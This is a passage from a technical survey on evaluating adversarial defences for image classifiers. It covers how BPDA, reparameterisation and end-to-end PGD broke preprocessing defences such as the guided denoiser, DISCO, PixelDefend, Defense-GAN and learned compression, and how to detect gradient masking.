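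A gradient can be correct but useless to PGD. If the front end rounds its output, a small enough h usually gives zero on the left and backpropagation gives zero on the right, so the two sides agree even though PGD cannot move. Repeating the measurement with an h larger than the gap between rounding levels can show that the loss does change.

### The guided denoiser

The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser of Liao and colleagues is the best-known case in which this procedure overturned a published result. They took 30,000 ImageNet training images, 30 from each class, and applied seven combinations of attack and classifier to produce their 210,000 training examples. The perturbation size varied at random from 1/255 to 16/255. The classifier, Inception v3, stayed fixed while they trained the denoiser to minimise

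$$\big\|f_{\text{scores}}(g(x'))-f_{\text{scores}}(x)\big\|_1,$$

the total difference between the classifier's raw scores for the denoised image and for the clean one. This training needs no labels.

The classifier-only tests used the fast gradient sign method and a four-step version of it. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the pipeline labelled 75.2% of the images correctly, compared with 69.8% for an adversarially trained Inception v3 and 14.5% for the bare classifier. A related version of the denoiser won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, where other teams supplied the attacks.

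Liao and colleagues also noticed that the denoised images contained more pixel-level noise than the adversarial ones. The denoiser removed some of the adversarial perturbation but added changes of its own, which they called a "favorable perturbation", that pushed the classifier towards the right answer. This may have made the pipeline easier to break, since an attacker who can influence those changes can try to make them unfavourable.

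In February 2018, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues treated the denoiser and classifier as a single network in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. At a budget of 2/255 for both attacks, the pipeline labelled 75% of ImageNet images correctly when the attack was computed on the classifier alone, and 0% under PGD through both networks. Their PGD used a margin loss, a random start and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its step sizes automatically.

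Two months later, Athalye and Carlini reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255 without any of those refinements. They ran unmodified PGD with cross-entropy on the code and trained weights that Liao and colleagues had released. Their targeted attack, for which they chose the wrong label in advance, also succeeded every time.

Adding a preprocessing network can make a classifier less robust. Uesato and colleagues cite a 2014 example in which Gu and Rigazio put a denoising autoencoder in front of a classifier of handwritten digits. The autoencoder protected against an attacker who did not know about it, but the combined model was more vulnerable than the classifier alone to an attacker who did.

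### DISCO

An evaluator can include the front end in the attack and still use the wrong gradient, as a later defence, *DISCO* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022), shows. DISCO rebuilds an image one pixel at a time. An encoder computes 64 features for every pixel, and a small network predicts each pixel's clean colour from the features in the surrounding 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Ho and Vasconcelos trained DISCO on 50,000 pairs of clean and attacked images to reproduce the clean colours.

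With AutoAttack computed on the classifier alone at 8/255, the pipeline correctly labelled 85.56% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 89.26% of clean ones. Ho and Vasconcelos compared the 85.56% with 66.58% for a leading adversarially trained network, but the comparison was uneven because AutoAttack had full access to that network but none to DISCO.

The DISCO paper simulated an attacker who knew about the defense by using BPDA, which replaces DISCO's gradient with that of a substitute. Robust accuracy was 47.18% with one copy of DISCO and 57.77% with five in a row. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead backpropagated through DISCO. They ran both PGD and AutoAttack and reported the lower robust accuracy, which was 0%.

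BPDA is meant for front ends without a usable derivative, but DISCO has one. BPDA usually treats the front end as if it returned its input unchanged. In the two-value example, this approximation gives the gradient (1, 4) and the attack fails, just as it does with a detached tensor. DISCO is far more complicated, but a similar error would explain the gap between 47.18% and 0%. It could also explain why accuracy under BPDA rose with five copies of DISCO, since the approximation may become less accurate with each copy. Ho and Vasconcelos interpreted the rise as extra protection, and testing that would require exact gradients through all five copies.

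Ho and Vasconcelos also argued that DISCO puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because attacking both networks takes more memory than training the defence. They estimated memory use from the number of parameters, and DISCO has 1.6 million, usually fewer than the classifier. By their estimate, attacking the classifier with one copy of DISCO usually takes less than twice the memory of attacking the classifier alone.

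### When end-to-end PGD is a fair test

The 0% results for the guided denoiser and DISCO remain valid even if PGD was not the best possible attack. A high robust accuracy is a fair estimate only if the gradient was exact and pointed in a useful direction for the attack, and the search converged.

An inexact gradient can reverse the conclusion about a defence. Lee and Kim tested SODEF, which adds a component based on a differential equation to make a classifier's output more stable. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 57.76% with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient with a numerical equation solver, and 49.28% with direct backpropagation. The underlying classifier scored 53.69% without SODEF, so the defence appeared to improve robustness under the first method and reduce it under the second. Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating through the full defence whenever memory allows,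 but diffusion purifiers often require too much memory.

PGD can fail to find adversarial examples even when the front end is differentiable throughout and the gradient is exact. Comparing PGD with an attack that does not use backpropagation can reveal such failures. Uesato and colleagues made this comparison on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, using SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random changes to the image. Robust accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD. This supports PGD as a test of that classifier, but the classifier had no front end, so a pipeline needs its own comparison.

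Convergence is the easiest condition to check but also the easiest to misread, because an attack with no gradient to follow makes no progress and its loss curve is flat from the beginning. On the classifier trained by defensive distillation, PGD left robust accuracy at 95%, while a corrected attack reduced it to 1%. Pintor and colleagues' convergence check missed this failure, but their zero-gradient check detected it.

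## Attacking front ends that give no usable gradient

PGD succeeded against the guided denoiser and DISCO because both are ordinary differentiable networks. Other front ends round their output or search for a clean image over many steps, so their gradient may be zero, undefined or too distorted to follow. Athalye and colleagues developed two ways to attack them. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real front end but uses the gradient of a simpler function. Reparameterisation avoids the front end's gradient by searching only among images that the front end should leave unchanged.

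### BPDA with the identity as stand-in

Most front ends return an image close to the one they receive, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest form of BPDA therefore uses the gradient of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Run the real front end on the current image x to get z = g(x).
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the loss.
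3. Backpropagate through the classifier to get the gradient with respect to z.
4. Treat that gradient as the gradient with respect to x, and take an ordinary PGD step on x.

This amounts to leaving the front end's Jacobian out of the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In code, it takes one line:

```
z = x + detach(g(x) - x)
```

The value of z is exactly g(x), but the software tracks the gradient only through the first x. A denoiser with a detached noise estimate has the same gradient by accident. Using this gradient is a fault when the exact one is available and useful, but here it gives the attack a direction it would otherwise lack.

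Suppose an image has a single value x, the front end rounds it to z, the nearest multiple of 0.25, and the classifier's margin is z − 0.6. The original input is x = 0.70 and the budget ε is 0.1. The front end rounds 0.70 to 0.75, so the margin is 0.15 and the label is correct. The table shows BPDA on this input with a step size of 0.05.

| Step | x | Front end's output | Margin | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
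|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0 | 1 |

PGD with the true gradient never leaves 0.70. BPDA lowers x at each step, since a gradient of 1 means a smaller x should give a smaller margin. The pipeline makes an error when x reaches 0.60. The first step doesn't change the margin, so an attack that stops when the loss stalls could end just before it would have succeeded.

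### Why the real front end stays on the forward pass

Removing the front end and attacking what is left amounts to using the identity as a stand-in. This is the classifier-only attack, even if the resulting image is then tested on the real pipeline. It computes the classifier's gradient at x, but the deployed classifier receives g(x), where the gradient can point in quite a different direction.

With the real front end on the forward pass, the attack always starts from the image the classifier will receive, and the attacker can see when an attempt has succeeded. In the rounding example, a pipeline without the rounding has a margin of exactly 0 at x = 0.60, so the attacker would miss the error that the real pipeline makes there.

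Athalye and colleagues tried using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes. This attack failed completely against PixelDefend, a purifier discussed below, and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, which converts each colour value to a row of ones and zeros.

### Smoothed and learned stand-ins

Thermometer encoding also shows why the identity is not always an option. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000, so each colour value turns into ten numbers and the output no longer has the same shape as the input. The k-th of these numbers jumps from 0 to 1 when x passes k/10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump, on the backward pass only, with

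$$s_k(x)=\min\big(\max(x-k/10,\;0),\;1\big),$$

which rises steadily once x is above k/10. The designers of the defence had built their own attack for it, and on CIFAR-10 that attack left 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. BPDA left 1% at about half that budget and 0% at the full one.

For a general stand-in s, the attack replaces the front end's Jacobian with that of s:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)\;\approx\;J_s(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

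The code becomes `z = s(x) + detach(g(x) - s(x))`. An attacker who can't write down a suitable s can train one by running the front end on many images and fitting an ordinary network to the outputs. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) did this for image compression models. They trained a U-Net for 20 epochs to reproduce each model's output, adding noise to the images on three of every four passes so that the U-Net would also learn the model's output on perturbed inputs.

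A stand-in that matches the front end's output more closely can be worse for the attack. A smooth staircase that copies the rounding function almost perfectly is nearly flat between its jumps, so its gradient is almost as useless as the rounding function's. The stand-in has to capture how the output changes over distances comparable to the budget.

Athalye and colleagues needed only the identity to attack several fixed transformations, including JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. They combined it with EOT against two random methods, one of which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images. The designers had reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet for their best transformations, but the attack reduced accuracy with the strongest one to 0% at the smallest budget they had considered.

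### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) builds a purifier from PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it. The purifier goes through the image in that order and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16/255 of the original. A CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 such choices, each of which depends on the earlier ones, and picking the most probable value has no useful derivative.

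At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the strongest of their attacks on an ordinary classifier left 0% accuracy without the purifier and 46% with it. Accuracy on clean images was 85% with the purifier. They had computed these attacks on the classifier alone, so they also considered whether someone could attack both networks together. They gave three reasons to think that this would be hard:

- They had tried it. They wrote out the purification steps as one long differentiable network and ran an iterative gradient attack through it. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It took about 10 hours for 100 images on one graphics card.
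- Gradient descent handled the generative model badly. When they used a standard gradient-based optimiser to look for more probable images, it usually found less probable ones.
- They had trained the two networks separately. A change that makes an image more probable should therefore have little in common with a change that causes an error, which would make it hard to fool both networks at once.

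The first two reasons concern how well gradients work and give little evidence about whether adversarial examples exist. The third wrongly assumes that the attacker has to make the image more probable, when the attacker only needs the classifier to mislabel the purifier's output. Song and colleagues did not claim to have settled the question and promised to release their code so that others could attempt an attack.

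Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, with the identity function replacing PixelDefend on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 9% at essentially the same budget. They attacked a reconstruction of the defence, with a newer version of PixelCNN and their own classifier, but these differences probably don't explain so large a gap. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier also didn't make it more robust.

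BPDA also needed less computation, because it runs the purifier forward but never backpropagates through it. PixelDefend could purify 3.6 images per second on the same graphics card that had taken 10 hours to run the failed attack. At that speed, purifying 100 images at each of 100 BPDA steps would take about 46 minutes.

### Defense-GAN

#### Backpropagating through the search

Defense-GAN normally takes 200 gradient-descent steps from each of 10 random starting points to find the generator code z whose image is closest to the input. To backpropagate through the front end, an attacker has to differentiate every step of that search.

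Samangouei and colleagues expected this to protect the defence, arguing that the computation becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. They tested three white-box attacks against four classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits, and even gave the attacker the random starting points. Accuracy was at least 91.6% in every test.

They also reported that more search steps made the pipeline more robust. One classifier's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. But on another classifier, accuracy on clean images rose from 92.7% to 98.6% over the same range. The longer search reconstructs digits better, which could account for much of the improvement under attack.

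*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (Alirezaei and Tasdizen, 2022) gives a geometric reason for the weak gradient. The images that a generator can produce form a surface, or manifold, within the space of all images. Many different inputs have the same closest point on this surface, so a small change to the input often leaves the output unchanged. This argument applies to changes that point away from the surface. A change along the surface moves the closest point, so an attacker can still search in those directions.

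#### Adversarial examples on the generator's manifold

In reparameterisation, the attacker writes the adversarial image as x′ = h(z), where h is differentiable and the front end g should leave h's outputs unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The pipeline f(g(h(z))) then reduces to f(h(z)), and the attacker can optimise z without differentiating g. For Defense-GAN, the generator can serve as h because any image it produces is already on the generator's manifold.

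Athalye and colleagues therefore minimised

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where ℓ is small when the classifier mislabels the image and c sets the balance between the two terms. They began at the code whose image was closest to x and took 50,000 steps, which required less than a minute per image, since each step differentiates the generator only once.

The attack found an adversarial example for every image. The average ℓ2 change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the classifier without a front end. So even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have increased the change needed by only 46%.

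#### Why 55% accuracy remained

These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. A perfect projector would return G(z) unchanged, but the real one starts from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it ends at a slightly different image. The attack minimized the change needed to cause an error, so most of its images probably lay just across the classifier's decision boundary. A small error in the projection could then restore the correct label.

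Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA with the identity, which runs the real search on every forward pass. This reduced accuracy to 55%, with ℓ2 changes of up to about 4.0. (They report this limit as 0.0051 because they divide the ℓ2 size by the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.) Accuracy fell no further because neither attack suited the actual front end. Reparameterisation assumes a perfect search, and the identity ignores that every output has to lie on the generator's manifold.

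#### The latent-space attack

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, closed most of this gap in a 2019 version of their paper. They also searched over the generator's codes, but required the image to remain adversarial when someone disturbs it slightly. Their attack solves

$$\max_z\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\ell_{\text{wrong}}\Big(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784}\le 0.0051.$$

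Here ℓ_wrong is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, τ is random noise, and σ sets its size. At each step, the attack averages over 100 noise draws. This applies EOT to the projection error. If every image near G(z) is also misclassified, the exact point where Defense-GAN's search ends matters less.

With σ at 0.5, the attack reduced accuracy on the full MNIST test set to 3% against the version of Defense-GAN that Athalye and colleagues had attacked, which used 20,000 search steps. The original 200-step version gives more variable reconstructions, so Jalal and colleagues tried six larger values of σ for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. Some of those successes may have been luck, because a random defence can misclassify an image by chance on any of the six attempts.

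The noise was essential. In a separate experiment on photographs of faces, the same researchers searched for pairs of similar generated images that the classifier labelled differently. They found many, but none changed the label after passing through the real projection step.

#### An objection to the budget

Morlock and Wang (2020), in *MAD-VAE*, argued that some of the attack's successes are not adversarial examples. The attack moves along the generator's manifold, so it can turn one digit into a convincing picture of another. If a person would also read the new image as a different digit, the classifier has made no mistake. They gave an example with an ℓ2 change of 3.82, just inside the limit of 4.0.

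This is a fair criticism of the 3% figure, though they did not count how often it happens. It applies to the budget more than the method, since 4.0 is a generous budget on MNIST. Jalal and colleagues used 1.5 when they trained a robust classifier in the same paper. The criticism also does little to weaken the result against a perfect projector, where the average change was 2.1. Counting successes at smaller budgets would show how much protection the real projector adds.

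Later work has mostly considered the question settled. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes Defense-GAN as broken by the latent-space attack. Alirezaei and Tasdizen list accuracies of 26.61% under BPDA and 85.2% under PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and credit both to an earlier paper. Their table gives an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but its MNIST figure for BPDA is the same 55% that Athalye and colleagues measured under an ℓ2 budget, so it is unclear which budget the 26.61% refers to.

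### Learned compression

Compression is an appealing front end because it discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation. A learned compression model uses one network to encode the image compactly and another to rebuild it. Some models are trained only to stay close to the original pixels, which tends to leave visible artefacts. Others are trained to make the result look like a natural photograph, so they generate plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree.

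Räber and colleagues tested whether realism makes such a front end harder to attack. They placed several compression models in front of standard ImageNet classifiers and tried six attacks:

- PGD on the classifier alone.
- PGD through the whole pipeline, with a smooth version of JPEG where necessary.
- BPDA with the identity.
- BPDA with a trained U-Net.
- An attack that ignores the classifier and makes the compression model distort the image as much as possible.
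- An attack on models with adjustable realism, which takes the gradient from the same model at a different realism setting.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier under the first four, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. CRDR is a model with adjustable realism, and HiFiC is related to Hyperprior but more realistic.

| Front end | Realism | Clean | Classifier-only PGD | PGD through pipeline | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
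|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Low | 70.30% | 60.76% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% |
| ELIC | Low | 60.03% | 57.59% | 9.01% | 27.24% | 4.98% |
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | High | 61.53% | 56.84% | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% |
| CRDR | Low | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% |
| CRDR | High | 61.72% | 57.36% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. The software can backpropagate through it, but PGD has no effect, and replacing its gradient with random noise gives almost the same accuracy. Treating Hyperprior as the identity in the backward pass is enough to break it. BPDA can therefore be necessary even when a front end is nominally differentiable.

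#### Whether realism adds robustness

For CRDR, PGD through the pipeline left 23.92% accuracy with high realism and 8.60% with low. Realism does not explain everything, since HiFiC did slightly worse than the low-realism version of CRDR. These figures also come from only 10 PGD steps, which is too few. In a test on 5,000 images, Räber and colleagues increased the number of steps:

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
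|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Most of the apparent robustness at 8/255 disappeared with a longer attack, and accuracy was still falling at 400 steps. At the smaller budget of 4/255, accuracy after 400 steps was 19.22% with high realism and 7.68% with low realism. Part of the high-realism version's advantage comes from better accuracy on clean images, but it also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%.

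Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the benefit of realism, because PGD brings the accuracy of both versions close to zero at larger budgets and the loss around attacked images is about equally uneven for both. They accept that both versions of CRDR mask their gradients to some extent. Their evidence supports a real difference between the two versions, but a better attack could still lower the absolute figures. For example, taking the gradient from a less realistic setting reduced the high-realism version's accuracy from 23.92% to 21.18%.

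They also read one result as a sign of masking, but a difference in the number of attack steps may explain it more simply. At 16/255, the U-Net attack left 7.98% accuracy on high-realism CRDR, and PGD through the pipeline left 13.93%. The U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and PGD for 10. When PGD also ran for 100 steps, it left 2.54%.

#### Repeated compression

Some defences compress an image repeatedly, on the theory that each round removes more of the perturbation. Räber and colleagues tested 50 rounds of JPEG at 8/255. When PGD computed the gradient through all 50 rounds, accuracy was 67.92%, close to the 69.92% on clean images. When they took the gradient from a single round instead, accuracy fell to 7.10%, compared with 5.50% for a defence that used only one round.

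The reverse experiment confirms that the extra rounds had only spoiled the gradient. When the defence used one round and the attack took its gradient from 25, robust accuracy was 68.14%. Robust accuracy depended on the number of rounds in the attack and hardly at all on the number in the defence. A shorter version of a repetitive front end can therefore be a good stand-in for computing the gradient, and it needs no training.

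Plain JPEG remains weak in newer applications. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for pages that an AI agent processes. With JPEG, accuracy on 60 pages was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did.

### What a failed BPDA attack shows

If a BPDA attack succeeds, the evaluator doesn't need to justify the stand-in, because the final images are scored on the real pipeline. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. In the rounding example, a budget of 0.07 would let BPDA reach only 0.63, which still rounds to 0.75, so the attack fails because no permitted input causes an error. If the front end instead inverted the image before rounding it, the identity's gradient would have the wrong sign and push x in the wrong direction at every step, so the attack could fail even if many adversarial examples existed.

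The resulting error can be large. On high-realism CRDR, BPDA with the identity left 50.77% accuracy at 8/255, which would look impressive if a paper reported no other adaptive attack. PGD with the model's own gradient left 23.92% with the same number of steps and 6.46% with 400 steps. BPDA also overestimated DISCO's robustness. For Hyperprior, however, BPDA was the stronger attack. Neither kind of gradient is reliably better, so evaluators should use both when they can.

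Training a stand-in doesn't guarantee a better attack either, even with a lot of computation. In an experiment that used about 2,000 GPU hours, Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net to imitate a diffusion purifier and used it to attack 100 images at 8/255. The pipeline labelled 69% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 68% of the clean ones, yet earlier researchers had attacked the same purifier successfully using its own gradients. Räber and colleagues suspect that the U-Net could not capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run. A network trained to predict a variable output tends to learn something like its typical value, which may be a poor guide to how a particular run responds to a perturbation.

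Researchers still use the identity as the backward pass when they attack diffusion purifiers. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) combines this with EOT in its adaptive attack on systems that clean audio before checking whether a voice is fake. The forward pass correctly includes the whole defence, but the backward pass treats a long random process as if it did nothing. The resulting error rates measure only this attack's success, and a better gradient could raise them considerably.

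## Telling real robustness from hidden gradients

PixelDefend's choice of pixel values and Defense-GAN's long search obviously obstruct the gradient. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a front end with neither feature, and PGD still had almost no effect on it.

### A differentiable denoiser that defeats PGD

DnCNN is a standard denoising network made of convolutional layers. A skip connection carries the input image straight to the output, so the layers only have to compute a correction. Designers usually add such connections to help gradients pass through a deep network. Boytsov and colleagues used DnCNN as a front end to an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier's weights and trained the front end on images attacked with PGD. This training made at most one pass through the data, at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶,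 while adversarial training on CIFAR-10 typically takes dozens of passes.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a common classifier, on 500 CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. PGD ran for 50 steps from each of five starting points. Zero-order PGD changes pixel values slightly and measures how the loss changes, instead of backpropagating.

| Model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square | Zero-order PGD | BPDA |
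|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91% | 0% | not run | 1% | 3% | not run |
| With front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Three classifiers, one chosen at random | 92% | 2% | not run | 76% | 66% | not run |
| The same, each with a front end | 91% | 89% | 70% (with Square) | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88% without lowering clean accuracy. But accuracy under Square, the random-search attack in AutoAttack, was 1% with or without the front end, and accuracy under BPDA, with the identity replacing the front end on the backward pass, was 0%. Adversarial examples still existed, but PGD failed to find them when the front end was in place.

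The attack that worked best against the DnCNN front end, BPDA, made almost no use of it. After so little training, DnCNN hardly changes the image, so Boytsov and colleagues ran BPDA with the classifier's gradient at the input image. Against the guided denoiser, PGD through both networks was stronger. It reduced accuracy to zero, while the classifier-only attack left about 75%. An evaluator cannot know in advance which of the two approaches will be stronger.

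The full AutoAttack includes Square, so it would have broken the single pipeline. Boytsov and colleagues made Square fail too by building three pipelines and choosing one at random for each prediction. Square keeps a change if it improves the score, but this comparison is unreliable when the scores before and after the change come from different models.

Their most extreme result used classifiers first adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255. A random ensemble of three, each with a front end, labelled 94.4% of clean images correctly and 90.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 71.1% for the best model on RobustBench at the time. When they attacked the classifiers without the front ends and gave the resulting images to the ensemble, its accuracy was 18.2%.

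AutoAttack failed when the models were random and also masked their gradients. Randomness alone does not explain the failure. On random ensembles of three different classifiers without front ends, AutoAttack left between 29% and 47% accuracy, slightly below the classifiers' average accuracy when PGD attacked them one at a time. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a random model, but the version it then recommends contains only gradient attacks.

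#### What remains unexplained

Boytsov and colleagues show that the cause is gradient masking. They also ruled out the usual numerical faults by recording gradients during 50-step attacks. No value was infinite or undefined, and the share of very small values was modest both with and without the front end. The front end produced more extreme values, by one or two orders of magnitude. They found only one earlier case of a fully differentiable convolutional network gaining resistance to PGD from its training procedure. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes that case, which involved differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to protect the data. The effect appeared only on MNIST and at low accuracy.

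They do not explain how one short round of training misdirects the gradient while leaving the image almost unchanged. It is at least mathematically possible. Take a front end that changes a single pixel value x to

$$g(x)=x+0.001\,\sin(2000x).$$

The output never differs from the input by more than 0.001, about a quarter of one colour level. But the slope of g ranges from −1 to 3 and has the wrong sign at a third of all points. Over any distance much larger than one colour level, the average slope is close to 1. Such fine ripples would fit both the extreme gradient values and the success of zero-order PGD, which can step across them if its changes to the input are large enough. This is a guess, and testing it would require measuring the trained front end's slope at several scales.

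### Comparing attacks that should come in a known order

Athalye and colleagues listed four signs of gradient masking in 2018: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, unbounded attacks fail on some images, and random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Every defence with masked gradients that they knew of showed at least one. Each sign indicates a problem with the attack's search, because an attack that should always succeed sometimes fails, or one that should be at least as strong as another is weaker.

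Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran most of these comparisons on a range of CIFAR-10 classifiers. None of the classifiers has a front end, but the tests work the same way on a pipeline because they treat it as one function. The table shows accuracy for four of the classifiers. SPSA is the gradient-free attack that Uesato and colleagues used.

| Classifier | Clean | One step, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
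|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 88.0% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |

Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published defences. The last classifier had ordinary training, except for a cap on the size of the gradients used to update its weights. Accuracy under PGD was only 3.5 points higher than under AutoAttack for the adversarially trained network, but 28.5 points higher for Feature Scatter and 34.5 points higher for Adversarial Interpolation.

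#### More steps and restarts

If PGD saves the best image it finds, extra steps and restarts can lower robust accuracy but cannot raise it. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps, and if accuracy then falls, the earlier figure was too high.

The test can also hint early that a standard tool is too weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* examines a classifier that makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several internal layers. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy, while plain PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. The strongest combination of attacks left 10.9%.

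Even a non-zero gradient can keep leading PGD to the same poor local maximum, so a search that has stopped improving may have missed a stronger attack. Restarts help only if some of them begin where the gradient is more useful.

#### One step against many

PGD can start in the same direction as the fast gradient sign method and then adjust its direction at each later step, so it should fool the model on at least as many images. If the one-step method fools the model on more than a few extra images, PGD is probably stuck or using a bad step size.

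Every classifier in the table passes, including the two published defences whose accuracy PGD overestimated by about 30 points. When the gradient is misleading throughout the permitted region, both attacks fail, and which one is stronger doesn't help distinguish real robustness from hidden gradients.

Gomes therefore also checks for a large gap in the expected direction, where PGD lowers accuracy much more than a one-step attack does. One network, trained on one-step attacks at 16/255, correctly labelled 71.0% of clean images and 88.5% of images altered by a one-step attack of that size. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. The gradient at the original image was misleading, but PGD's later steps still succeeded, so the 0% figure needed no correction. A large gap shows masking at the starting point, but PGD's final result can still be accurate.

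#### Gradient-free attacks

An attacker with gradients has more information than one without, so the gradient-free attacks Square and SPSA should do worse than PGD. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image. The gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images where PGD fails. RobustBench applies a looser rule and flags a model if Square alone gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks.

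As expected, ordinary adversarially trained networks are less accurate under standard PGD than under zero-order PGD. Boytsov and colleagues measured 42% accuracy under standard PGD and 53% under zero-order PGD for one ResNet-18, and found gaps of 9 and 13 points for two larger networks. With their front end, the order reversed, with 88% accuracy under standard PGD and 5% under zero-order PGD.

A weak gradient-free attack can miss hidden gradients. SPSA left Feature Scatter's accuracy at 67.0%, within a point of the PGD result, but AutoAttack later reduced it to 39.0%. Randomness also weakens gradient-free attacks. In the ensemble of adversarially trained pipelines, the front ends disabled AutoAttack's gradient attacks, and the random choice of model disabled Square, its gradient-free attack. The gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy and adding Square reduced it only to 90.8%, but the closeness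 of these results is not evidence of robustness.

#### Transfer from the classifier alone

The classifier-only attack can also test for masking, because it avoids the front end's gradient and its adversarial examples often transfer to the whole pipeline. If they fool the pipeline on many images where end-to-end PGD failed, the front end is masking the gradient. A few such images are normal, since no attack is perfect, but a fall in accuracy from 90.8% to 18.2% is clear evidence of masking.

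Carlini and colleagues advise using images that the source model mislabels with high confidence, because those just across its decision boundary may not transfer to the defended model. The source model should resemble the defended one as closely as possible, which for a pipeline can mean removing only the suspect part. In the ensemble of internal layers, the attackers suspected the rule that combined the layers' predictions, so they replaced it with a simple average and attacked that version. The resulting images reduced the real defence's accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%.

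If the images do not transfer, the evaluator learns little. The guided denoiser blocked most of them and had no robustness at all.

#### Random sampling

The simplest search draws random changes within the budget and checks each one. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 draws, and Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand on about a hundred images. If this search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the gradient attack is seriously flawed.

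Failing to find adversarial examples by random search is almost no evidence of robustness, because random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose the pipeline is linear and gives all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image the same weight w. An attack that moves every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by 3,072εw. If the directions are random, the typical change is only √3072 εw, or about 55εw, and the best of 100,000 draws reaches about 240εw. That is 8% of the change a working gradient attack produces, so a pipeline can withstand all 100,000 draws and still have no adversarial robustness.

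### Accuracy as the budget grows

A larger perturbation budget ε allows every image that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can never rise with ε. If measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed adversarial images at the larger budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports such a rise for one classifier of voting data, and traces gradient masking in its models to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The evaluator should compare the raw results at each budget, because carrying forward adversarial images found at smaller budgets would hide a rise.

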